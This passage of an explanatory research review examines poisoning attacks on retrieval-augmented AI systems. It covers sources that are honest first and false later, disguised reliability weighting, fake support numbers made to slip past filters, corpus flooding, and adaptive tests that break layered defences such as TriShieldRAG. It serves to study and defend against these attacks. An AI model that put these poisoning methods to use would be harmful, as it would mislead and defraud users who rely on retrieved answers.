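On eBay, buyers report whether a sale went well. A retrieval system rarely gets such reports, so it needs some other way to decide which contributions were good. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use agreement between sources instead. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability before it goes into service, in these steps:

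1. It takes a set of test questions and answers each one separately from each source's documents. A source with nothing relevant abstains.
2. It gives every source the same weight and takes a vote on each question.
3. It calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winning answers.
4. It sets the source's new weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

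The system then uses these weights to answer users' questions. In one example from the paper, two of six sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018, one dated it to November 2017, and three abstained. A plain vote picked 2018, which was wrong. The two sources that said 2018 had estimated reliabilities of only 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights added up to about 1.5. The source that said 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.3, so the system chose its answer.

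Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on sources they built from true and false documents, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The accuracy of a plain vote fell sharply once more than four of the nine were right only 10% of the time, while RA-RAG's accuracy fell much less.

They also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. For one politician, the estimate was 17.5%, close to the 16.5% of claims that fact-checkers had found true. For an account that posts breaking news, the estimate was too low, at 66% against 74%, probably because fewer other sources had covered such recent events.

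The bad sources in the hardest test lied about nearly everything, which makes them easy to spot. In the other main test, reliability varied more smoothly from source to source. In both, each source had a fixed probability of being right, so no source answered honestly while its reliability was being estimated and then lied about a chosen question. Suppose one of nine sources does this. It agrees with every winning answer during the estimation, so its w is 1 and its weight is 8, while an honest site that agrees 80% of the time has a weight of 6.2. If those two are the only sources that cover waivers, the attacker wins. A second such honest site would outvote the attacker. Including the false claim among the 200 test questions would hardly help, because one mismatch lowers w only to 0.995.

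RA-RAG's method of saving computing time would make a near-perfect record more useful to an attacker. It consults sources in order of reliability and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But an attacker who owned three of the most reliable sources on a subject would control three of the four votes, no matter how many honest sources ranked lower.

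Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly publish a lot of false information, for example after someone hacks its account. They consider this uncommon and suggest updating the reliability estimates continuously. Continuous updates should help against a sudden flood of false claims, but much less against a single well-chosen one.

### Agreeing with the majority to gain weight

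RA-RAG adapts a truth discovery method from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people small sums to label pictures or text and then combine their labels. Truth discovery methods estimate the right answers and the contributors' reliability together. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* that these methods treat a worker whose answers usually stay close to the majority's as more likely to be reliable. The surest way to get a high reliability score is therefore to repeat what most others say, whether or not it is true, and a worker who is right when the majority is wrong gets a lower score.

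Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out how an attacker could take advantage of this. They attacked the Dawid–Skene model, a widely used method that estimates how often each worker gives the right label. When there are two possible labels and a worker is right with probability a on both, that worker's label shifts the log-odds of the answer by

ln(a/(1 − a)).

A worker who is right 80% of the time therefore has a weight of 1.4, and one who seems to be right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, more than three 80% workers combined. A worker who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so someone who always lies helps the system.

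The attacker's workers therefore shouldn't always lie. In Miao and colleagues' attack, they agree with the honest workers on items where the honest majority is too strong to overturn. This raises their estimated reliability, and they use the extra weight on items where the vote is close. The attacker chooses the labels by maximising

(number of answers changed) + λ × (total estimated reliability of the malicious workers),

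where λ (not the forgetting factor here) sets how much the disguise matters.

Miao and colleagues added simulated malicious workers to three sets of labels from real workers. In one set, workers judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine, and each photograph had about eight labels. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final labels, while workers who always lied changed very few. Two malicious workers, each labelling 250 photographs, changed more than 10%.

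The attack changed at most about 2% of the answers in the third set, which was about the tone of tweets and had 20 labels per item. More labels per item probably made the honest majority harder to overturn, but this can't be the whole explanation. The second set, about whether two descriptions referred to the same product, had only three labels per item, and the attack still did less damage there than on the smiles. Honest workers may have disagreed more about smiles.

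This is the closest experimental evidence for gradual credibility building, but the setup differs from a retrieval system in important ways. The malicious workers submitted their honest and false labels together, so they didn't have to wait. The attacker also knew the aggregation method and, in the main tests, every label from the honest workers. The attack still beat simpler ones when the attacker knew those labels for only 30% of the items. On the open web, an attacker can read most of what honest sites have published, so this kind of knowledge is plausible.

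Fang and colleagues found that truth discovery was also vulnerable when workers estimated a number instead of choosing a label. They proposed two defences that substantially reduced the errors.

### Storing the last answer instead of scoring sources

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defends systems that answer the same question repeatedly as the web changes. It stores its previous answer and weighs it against the new documents, but it keeps no record of individual sources, so an attacker gains no trust directly by behaving honestly first. Early honesty could still help indirectly, because RADAR gives more weight to documents near the top of the search results, and a search engine may rank an established site higher.

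Like ReliabilityRAG, RADAR answers the question from each document separately and has a second model compare the answers in pairs, here scoring how strongly they agree or conflict. The system then labels each document i as kept (yᵢ = 1) or discarded (yᵢ = 0) so as to minimise

E = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping a document that conflicts with the consensus. Sᵢ is the penalty for discarding one that agrees with the consensus and ranks highly. Mᵢⱼ is the penalty for keeping only one of two documents that agree with each other. An algorithm from network theory finds the exact minimum total penalty.

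The previous answer takes part as if it were another document. Its S is the system's updated belief that the old answer is still right:

S_old = πL/(πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)).

Here π is the average support for the old answer among the documents from the previous round, and L is its average support among the new ones. A similar formula gives F for the old answer, using conflict instead of support.

Suppose nine in ten pages supported 24 hours last year, so π = 0.9, and every page clearly supports either 24 or 48 hours. If six in ten pages now give 48 hours, L is 0.4 and the belief in 24 hours is still 0.86. If nine in ten give 48 hours, the belief drops to 0.5, and if 19 in 20 do, it drops to 0.32. Belief in the stored answer therefore stays high after a partial shift but falls sharply when nearly all the pages change, as they might after the league really changed its rule.

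A slower attack could weaken this resistance. If the attacker had put 48 hours on four in ten pages last year, π would be 0.6. If six in ten pages then gave 48 hours this year, the belief in 24 hours would be 0.5 instead of 0.86. RADAR calculates π from the last round alone, so earlier years of support for 24 hours wouldn't help.

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions, with up to 50 web pages for each question and year. The right answer changed at least once for 78% of the questions. With a planted false page at the top of the results, RADAR gave the attacker's answer 18% of the time, compared with 53% for an undefended system and 28% for ReliabilityRAG. AstuteRAG did slightly better, at 17%, but answered only 48% of the questions correctly, while RADAR answered 64% correctly. When the planted page was halfway down the results or last, RADAR gave the attacker's answer 6% to 7%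 of the time.

Storing the old answer improved accuracy more than it reduced attack success. Chen and colleagues compared RADAR with a version that stored nothing, attacking both with planted instructions instead of false claims. When the planted text was at the top of the results, storing the answer raised accuracy from 48% to 64% but cut attack success only from 20% to 18%.

These tests don't cover slow poisoning. On their conference slides, Chen and colleagues distinguish one-time attacks from attacks that evolve over time, and the tests inserted false text into the results for different years. But each planted page was false from the start. No reported test included a source that was accurate in the early years and false later, or a campaign that slowly increased its share of the pages.

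Chen and colleagues describe one failure in which honest evidence was scarce. The question was which team had won a world football title, and the correct answers were Barcelona for 2015 and Real Madrid for 2016. The search returned only one informative page each year. The system accepted the planted page in 2015. In 2016, it filtered out the page that named Real Madrid, and the stored answer preserved the outdated result. They conclude that RADAR depends on honest evidence forming the largest group that agrees, and that when it doesn't, the stored answer can reinforce an error.

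### Two patient deceptions

Two well-known cases show how long people will spend building trust. Neither was an attack on a retrieval system.

The first involved xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin. During 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Many observers suspect those accounts were part of the same plan. Jia Tan later gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

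In February 2024, more than two years after the first patches, a new release contained a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March because remote logins on a test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but most stable versions didn't have it.

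The second case was on Chinese Wikipedia. Over about ten years, an editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on medieval Russian history that mixed real events with invented ones. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from a Moscow university, won praise from other editors and used extra accounts to fake support. In 2022, a novelist named Yifan read about a silver mine that Zhemao had made up and tried to follow the references. Some of them pointed to pages or editions that didn't exist.

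Jia Tan's case fits the strategy closely, because honest work came first and earned the right to publish releases. Zhemao's fits less well, since the fabrications started early and continued as the reputation grew. That reputation mainly protected Zhemao, as other editors had little reason to check a respected specialist's references. A system that retrieved from Chinese Wikipedia in those years could have repeated the fabrications, even though Zhemao wasn't targeting such systems.

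Freund found one problem by measuring how the software behaved, and Yifan found the other by looking up the sources. Neither needed to know anything about the author's record.

### What the strategy costs an attacker

The honest phase takes time, and the pages published during it can be useful. A blog that publishes 98 accurate pages before a false one has probably helped its readers more than it has harmed them, unless the false page was about something like a drug dose. Language models reduce the work, because an attacker can have one write accurate summaries of official news. But the attacker still has to wait if a source's score depends on how long it has been accurate, so that score is harder to raise quickly than one that counts pages.

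An attacker can use a good reputation to publish many false pages, though each one risks exposure. If each false page has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery permanently ends the source's reputation, the attacker can expect to publish 20 false pages, including the one discovered, or one for about every five honest pages. If the chance is 50%, the expected number falls to two, or one for every 49 honest pages. An operator can therefore make the attack take much more work by spot-checking trusted sources, even though people have the least reason to check them.

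Exposure also has to have consequences, so the operator has to recheck the source's other pages instead of removing only the one that somebody caught. If the attacker can return under a new name with a score of 1/2, they lose only the time it takes to rebuild their score. An attacker can also skip the honest phase by buying or hacking an established site.

Keeping a separate score for each subject would require even more work from the attacker. The statistics blog's record on goals and assists is weak evidence of its knowledge of league rules, so it would have to earn trust on rules separately. But most sources would then have only a few contributions on each subject, so their scores would be much less certain.

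How well gradual credibility building works against RAG can mostly only be inferred. Park and colleagues listed it but didn't test it, and neither Hwang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested it either. A first test would be simple to run on RA-RAG's benchmark. The tester would make one source accurate on all 200 questions used to estimate reliability, then make it give false answers to a few chosen questions, and measure how often the system repeated those answers as the number of honest sources covering the chosen questions grew.

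## Have these strategies been used outside the laboratory?

People have already planted false claims on the live web and got AI systems to repeat them. Most of these attacks took less effort than any of the four strategies would, often because they faced no known defence. Such attacks show that a system is vulnerable, but they aren't evidence that the attacker adapted to a defence.

### One page about hot dogs

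In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. The others were a mix of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that his site gets little traffic, but that Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours.

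Germain wrote the article in 20 minutes, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated its claim, as did AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, but Anthropic's Claude didn't. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for that topic during their conversation, AI Overviews described a sergeant in Portland who existed only on Germain's page.

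Germain didn't publish a success rate, so the test shows that the trick can work but not how often. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because hardly anyone had ever searched for it. Germain effectively had the information monopoly that Park and colleagues deliberately created for their security agents.

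Germain's test used none of the four strategies. He published one page under his own name, with no forged endorsement and no supporting sites. The invented contest slightly resembles a disguised claim, because the page cites its result as the basis for the ranking, but there is no sign that any system tried to check it. Claude answered differently, but that doesn't prove it has a better defence, since it may not have retrieved the page.

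Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title from him with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say that it was false.

If he is right, exposing the hoax helped keep it going, because a retriever matches the BBC article by topic even though the article debunks the hoax. But Notopoulos's page may have ranked badly for some other reason, or the company may have changed its system after the BBC story. We can't tell from one failed attempt which explanation is right.

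### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search to the definition of spam that opens its spam policy. The previous definition, according to Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions, covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's search systems into ranking content highly.

eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change to the BBC's investigation, but reports Google's position that it only clarified rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) likewise found no new rules in the update. If that is correct, the rules already applied when Germain published his page, and they didn't prevent AI Overviews from repeating it. He did nothing to get around them.

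Under the policy, Google may lower a site's ranking or remove the site from its results. It looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. Several of the policy's rules also cover ways of carrying out the four strategies, though most of these rules were written with ordinary search rankings in mind.

| What Google prohibits | Attack it could hinder | What an attacker might still do |
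|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced pages of little value, including sets of sites that hide how many pages there are | Corpus flooding | Publish a few well-written pages on separate sites |
| Outside content placed on a site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking | Authority mimicry through a trusted host | Post on a forum, since this rule exempts sites designed for users' posts |
| Expired domains bought mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value | Taking over credibility that somebody else built | Buy a site and keep publishing useful pages on it |
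| Pages added or altered by hackers | Planting a claim on a trusted site | Change a detail that the site's owner doesn't notice |

These rules target manipulation, but a false page can easily look like an honest one. Germain's article would clearly count as spam under the new wording, because he wrote it to influence AI answers, but it looked like just a short post on a personal website. To act against such a page, Google has to infer the writer's motive or discover that the claim is false.

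Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This is sensible for most sites, and it saves an established publisher from having to prove itself with every article. Attackers who build credibility gradually exploit this presumption. When part of a site seems to break the rule on outside content, Google can send it for human review.

As a result of that review, Google may penalise the pages directly for users outside the European Economic Area. For users inside it, Google may instead rank the pages separately from the main site, so that they lose the benefit of its reputation but receive no further penalty. In either case, the policy covers only Google's search results, so a chatbot that uses a different search index needs its own rules.

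### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank higher in search results). She told him companies were already doing the same thing on a large scale. In the interview, he described a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company listed itself first, followed by its competitors.

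He gave that figure from memory, and it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because a company can rank itself first and be right. But someone who reads the ranking on the company's own site can see who wrote it and allow for that, while someone who gets it from a chatbot may see only the ranking and mistake an advertisement for independent advice. This is a mild form of authority mimicry, whether or not the company intended it.

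Germain also found worse examples, including AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. The study is a much better example of a disguised claim than the hot-dog contest, but it isn't clear that the company wrote it with an AI system's checks in mind. It could just as well have been meant to impress customers who read it themselves.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Marketers call the practice of getting a brand into AI answers generative engine optimisation, and much of it is presumably honest. This makes a defence harder to design, because honest and dishonest companies will often use the same methods to get their pages retrieved.

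### Fake customer service numbers

Criminals have used similar methods to get people to call them. Gizmodo reported on research by the security company Aurascape, which found scammers' phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. People who asked how to contact a company got a scammer's number instead.

In September 2026, another security firm, Vigilance Security, described a larger campaign called Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the firm's researchers detected attacks involving 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel companies and banks. The attackers publish fake contact details where ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews may find them. Thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social networks.

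The researchers called some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and could then ask for payment card details. Globes describes call centres that charged far more than the official fees.

Dark Sourcery combines authority mimicry with corpus flooding. Ariel Simon, Vigilance's vice-president of research, told the security news site Dark Reading that the attackers use sites that seem authoritative, such as those of universities and public institutions, alongside forums, social networks and reviews, according to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*. A defence that counted different kinds of site as separate sources would therefore count a university page, a forum thread and a review as three sources for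 the same number.

The attackers also adapted to at least one kind of defence, text filters, by disguising the phone numbers so that filters miss them but AI systems can still read them. This is the clearest sign of adaptation in any of these cases, but a text filter is a fairly weak defence. There is no evidence that the attackers had to defeat a system that weighed its sources or looked up the number on the airline's own site, although looking it up would usually be easy.

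AI systems can still get the fake numbers from archived copies after a host deletes the posts, so the attackers have some protection even when the host acts quickly.

The figure of 374 is the number of brands targeted, not a success rate. IlSoftware.it stresses that it comes from the firm's own research, not an independent census. Kurir reports tens of thousands of pages and notes that nobody knows how many people have been deceived by them.

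The researchers also reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google classified misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", arguing that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

The problem remains even when answers vary in this way, so a tester who wants to know whether an answer is reproducible has to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer appears. Suppose a fake number appears in 5% of answers. Someone who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but if 10,000 customers ask once each, about 500 of them will get it.

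### Fake shops and downloads

In a study reported by The Verge in November 2026, Podqi, a company that protects intellectual property, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands. The questions were ones that shoppers might ask, such as where to buy a brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Podqi then checked the answers for risky sites, including fake versions of real shops, revived versions of defunct ones and sellers of counterfeit goods.

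Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* gives the sample as 6,795 answers, or 45 per brand, which would fit 15 questions put to each chatbot. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there (about one in 20 of all answers), 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

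ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If the three chatbots each answered the same number of questions, ChatGPT gave roughly four-fifths of all the warnings, and the other two warned shoppers only about 3% of the time. Gemini was the least likely to show a risky site, but apparently it rarely warned shoppers when it did.

Podqi defined risk broadly. It flagged 718 of the 4,437 domains it examined, but 367 were inactive and 351 were fraudulent. An inactive address can become dangerous if someone re-registers it, but until then it mostly wastes the shopper's time. If the rates above include answers with inactive addresses, they overstate how often a chatbot sent people to a working scam. Podqi also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection to brands.

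Failures were more common for smaller brands than for large ones, and 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional shops included risky sites. Some chatbots named a regional shop for a brand that had no official site in that country. A fake page then has no genuine page to compete with, as on other subjects with little honest coverage.

This is authority mimicry, and the revived domains also inherit the reputation their previous owners earned. But scammers built fake shops to catch search engine users long before chatbots could browse the web. The study doesn't establish that anyone designed these sites for AI systems, let alone to get past a particular defence.

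TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports a similar finding from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service. Landymore adds that the fake shops ChatGPT recommended included clones of defunct sites from well-known brands, and that these clones were built to steal banking details. A defunct brand is convenient to imitate because its owner is less likely to notice or complain.

The same method can spread malicious software. In April 2026, Microsoft found cases in which people asked chatbots where to download a program and got links to sites controlled by attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* (2026), the sites imitated the websites of popular hardware-monitoring tools. The downloads mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and gave the attackers remote access.

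Microsoft linked more than 150 domains to the operation. The evidence that chatbots played a part is more indirect, because it rests partly on traffic records that list chatbot conversations as a possible source of the visits. Microsoft describes the campaign as an extension of search engine poisoning, in which attackers push lookalike sites up the ordinary search results. The attackers may therefore have reached chatbot users without any special effort.

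### Political flooding and the Pravda network

Shops and help lines usually need to deceive one person at a time, but political campaigns can try to change what a chatbot tells everybody. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports that a coordinated network of fake local news sites in 14 US states was publishing material about political races. Researchers believe its purpose was to make chatbots favour certain candidates. This is an attempt at corpus flooding on subjects where real local coverage may be thin. The network's existence doesn't show that it changed any answers, because its pages have no effect until a chatbot uses them.

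The same question has caused a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the organisation suggested that they might be intended for the software that collects text for language models.

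In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers. They linked to articles from the network in 56 answers (12%).

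In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the material was disputed or unverified. Most of the references appeared in answers about narrow subjects that reliable publishers had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a lack of other sources explained the problem better than successful manipulation did.

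The choice of questions could account for much of this difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network was already spreading, and two-thirds of its questions pushed the chatbot towards them. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see false claims. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim a third of the time on subjects with little honest coverage, and never on others. A study that asks only about those subjects will find a rate of about 33%, but a study in which they make up 15% of the questions will find a rate of 5% for the same chatbot.

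A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, shows that the wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite sources linked to the Russian state. The institute put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, and reported the results in October 2025. About 18% of the answers cited such sources. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for questions that asked for help making a pro-Russian case. These sources included state media as well as the Pravda network, so the figures don't measure the network's influence alone.

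Even if missing coverage explains the answers, manipulation is still possible, because subjects with little coverage are the easiest to flood and an attacker can create one by inventing a story. It is harder to tell whether the Pravda network's pages caused the answers. The network mostly republishes claims that also appear elsewhere, so a chatbot could repeat one without using a Pravda page. Even a link to a Pravda page doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, as the experiments on citation laundering showed.

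A researcher could test this by running the same questions with and without the network's pages in the search results. None of these three audits did that, and none established whether a chatbot had a source-diversity defence that the network's volume helped to overcome. The audits also all date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced or updated most of the chatbots. The network is good evidence that somebody can flood the web cheaply, but much weaker evidence that flooding defeats a defence.

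### The attacks nobody counts

All these cases became public because somebody looked for them or wanted attention. Germain announced his own hoax. Vigilance Security and Podqi, which both sell services that address the problem, searched for fake contacts and shops. Fraud also leaves victims, and some will complain when they lose money.

Many successful attacks would leave no such trace. Someone who reads that the waiver period is 48 hours, and never needs to act on it, has no reason to question the answer. The same is true of a false detail in a company's history or a slightly flattering account of a candidate. Even a person who discovers the mistake may take it for an ordinary model error, because chatbots often make mistakes when no one has attacked them.

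None of these campaigns is known to have built its own record of honest work first. The xz Utils and Zhemao cases came closest to that strategy, but they weren't aimed at retrieval systems. Attackers may not bother to build credibility gradually when a single page is enough. It's also possible that a patient attacker with an honest-looking site hasn't been caught, since the most careful attackers should be the hardest to find.

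Failed attacks are even less visible. We know about Notopoulos's failure because she is a journalist who made the attempt publicly, as a joke. A scammer whose pages never reach an AI answer has no reason to announce it, and the company whose filter removed them may never learn what they were for. Ten known successes could therefore mean that the defences hardly work, if there were 12 attempts, or that they stop nearly everything, if there were 12,000.

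Companies that run AI search could give outsiders some idea of how many attempts were behind the known successful attacks. They can record which pages they retrieved, which ones they filtered out and which answers relied on a page they later removed as spam, and they could publish the counts. These counts would still miss attacks that the companies failed to detect.

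## How should a defence be tested against an attacker who knows it?

Attacks on live systems provide little evidence of how well defences work, because most of the attackers probably didn't have to get past one. To test a defence, defenders have to attack their own system the way someone who had read its documentation would.

Most published tests do something easier. They take the planted texts from an earlier paper, usually *PoisonedRAG*, and count how often those texts still work. Write ASR(D, a) for the success rate of attack a against defence D, and a₀ for the old attack. Then

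ASR(D, a₀) ≤ max ASR(D, a),

where the maximum covers every attack that the attacker could afford. The left side can be 1% while the right side is 90%. The people who designed D had usually read about a₀, so a low figure on the left may only mean that they built D to stop it. Trying more attacks can reveal that the maximum is higher than anyone thought, but it can't prove that the maximum is low. That takes a proof like RobustRAG's, which holds only up to a stated number of planted passages.

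Research on image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool, showed why defences should be tested against attackers who know them. As Mohanty and colleagues recount, Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven hid the signal that standard attacks follow without making the classifier more robust, and attacks tailored to each one broke them. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences with tailored attacks, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reached a similar conclusion about recent defences for language models.

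### How TriShieldRAG's layers failed

TriShieldRAG, the three-layer system that stopped nearly all of the original PoisonedRAG texts, is the clearest example of this problem in RAG.

Its first layer gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score 0.5 or more. PoisonedRAG's software copies the target question into every planted text, and the layer adds exactly 0.5 for that. All 500 planted texts therefore scored exactly 0.5 and were blocked. Without the copied question, they scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and all got through. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after this change.

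| Test set | Planted texts | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The original attack had hardly tested the other two layers, because so few planted texts reached them. The second layer gives each retrieved passage a trust score, based 45% on the label of its source, 35% on the words it shares with the other retrieved passages and 20% on its relevance to the question. In the third layer, three models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) read the surviving passages and vote. If no two of them agree, the system discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds a second vote.

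Planted texts that make the same false claim tend to use the same words, so they raise each other's trust scores. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to become a problem only once half of the retrieved passages were planted. On Natural Questions, planted passages began to look more consistent than honest ones at about 21%. The figure was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Past that point, an honest passage could have the lowest trust score, and when the models disagreed, the system threw it out and voted again on the rest.

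Using models from three companies didn't help much, because all three read the same passages. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Mohanty and colleagues controlled how many of the five passages were planted. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted passage, 42% with two and 99% with five. The models' average agreement was 0.94 with no planted passages and 0.96 with all five planted, so their agreement showed only that the passages were consistent with each other.

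The first layer failed independently because of a change in formatting, and the other two failed together because they relied on the same poisoned evidence. All three failed even though the experiment helped the defence by labelling the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source, which lowered their trust scores. A real attacker would avoid such a label.

It is less certain that the defence did harm. The rise from 56% to 62% persisted when Mohanty and colleagues repeated the test, but each repeat used the same 100 questions. Either rate could easily move by five points or more with a different 100, and HotpotQA showed no such rise. It is safer to conclude that the defence gave no protection against the adapted attack.

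### When layers add up

Suppose a defence has three layers, and a planted document gets past each of them 30% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Suppose three layers each miss 30% of planted documents. If the misses are independent, 2.7% of the documents get past all three layers, but if one change to the document defeats every layer, up to 30% can. Now suppose only 10% of planted documents exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and the layers are independent for the rest. Each layer must then miss about 22% of the remaining documents to keep its overall miss rate at 30%. The total that gets through is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, which is about four times the independent figure.

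The tester therefore can't use the rates for separate layers to work out how strong the combination is. The tester needs to know how often the second layer fails on documents that got past the first, and how often the third fails on documents that got past both.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, argue that layers with different weaknesses force an attacker to meet several constraints at once. Their first layer groups the retrieved documents using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second removes documents whose opening is too similar to the question. The third uses a language model to compare each document separately with the model's memory. A planted document would have to rank highly for the question, fall in the largest group, have an opening that isn't too similar to the question, and not conflict with the model's memory.

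They define four levels of attacker by how much each knows.

| Level | What the attacker knows about the defence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| 1 | Its general design, but not its settings | Yes |
| 2 | Also which second embedding model it uses | No |
| 3 | Also the filter's thresholds and the answer that the checking model remembers | No |

At level 0, the first two layers cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. At level 1, the attacker reworded the part of each planted text that resembled the question. Nearly all the reworded texts were still among the 50 documents retrieved, but the second layer caught almost none of them. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two layers and 15% with all three.

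That is a much better result than TriShieldRAG's. The rewording defeated one layer and left the others working, probably because they used different evidence. TRIS's third layer compares each document separately with a memory that the attacker didn't write, so agreement among many planted documents doesn't help the attacker there.

But the level 1 attacker beat only the easiest layer. Nobody has tested whether an attacker who targets all three layers can meet all the constraints together, and Bin Munir and colleagues call this the most important remaining gap in their evaluation. One of their experiments also weakens the argument. They replaced the second embedding model with the one the retriever used, which should have removed one of the separate constraints. Attack success was 33% instead of 32% on Natural Questions and 53% instead of 44% on HotpotQA, and both differences could be chance.

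Other results fit the argument better. Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attack tuned to the retriever but not to TRIS. It succeeded about 74% of the time with no defence, 57% against the first layer alone and about 71% against the third alone. If each layer had cut success by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the two together would have reduced the rate to about 55%, but the measured rate was 28%. One possible reason is that an answer often changes only when several planted passages survive, so two layers that each remove a few can together stop an attack that neither would stop alone.

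Adding a layer can also weaken a defence. Against the original attack on Natural Questions, the first two layers let 3% through, but all three let 9% through because the third sometimes removed honest passages.

The third layer also depends on the model's training having covered the subject. It abstained on all ten questions about events after that training. The other two layers still removed all the planted documents, but those were the original kind. If the attacker had reworded them, only the first layer would have been left. A good next test would combine reworded documents with questions about events after the model's training.

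### A failed adaptation isn't proof

Many retrievers compare only the meanings of a question and a passage. A hybrid retriever also counts shared keywords, and scores each document by

score = α × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − α) × (keyword match).

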